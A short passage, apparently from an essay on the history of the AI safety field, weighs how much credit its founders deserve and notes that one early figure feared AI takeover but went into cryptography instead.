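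These arguments reduce each founder's share of the credit, but they don't show that the field would have appeared at the same time without any of them. Forty years passed between Wiener's warning and the Singularity Institute. Vinge was a computer science professor, yet he apparently never joined the early mailing lists or worked with anyone in AI safety. The participant who praised his essay was puzzled that "a bunch of kids/students" had founded the field, rather than someone with an established reputation. Ngo was less surprised, because he thinks young outsiders often start new fields and he didn't consider the seven years from Vinge's essay to 2000 a long time.

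Rapid progress in AI would almost certainly have made more researchers worry about it eventually. The founders' clearest contribution was to give people who were already worried somewhere to go. The same participant had begun to fear an AI takeover after reading one of Vinge's novels as a college freshman in 1994, but assumed plenty of smarter people would work on safety and went into cryptography instead.
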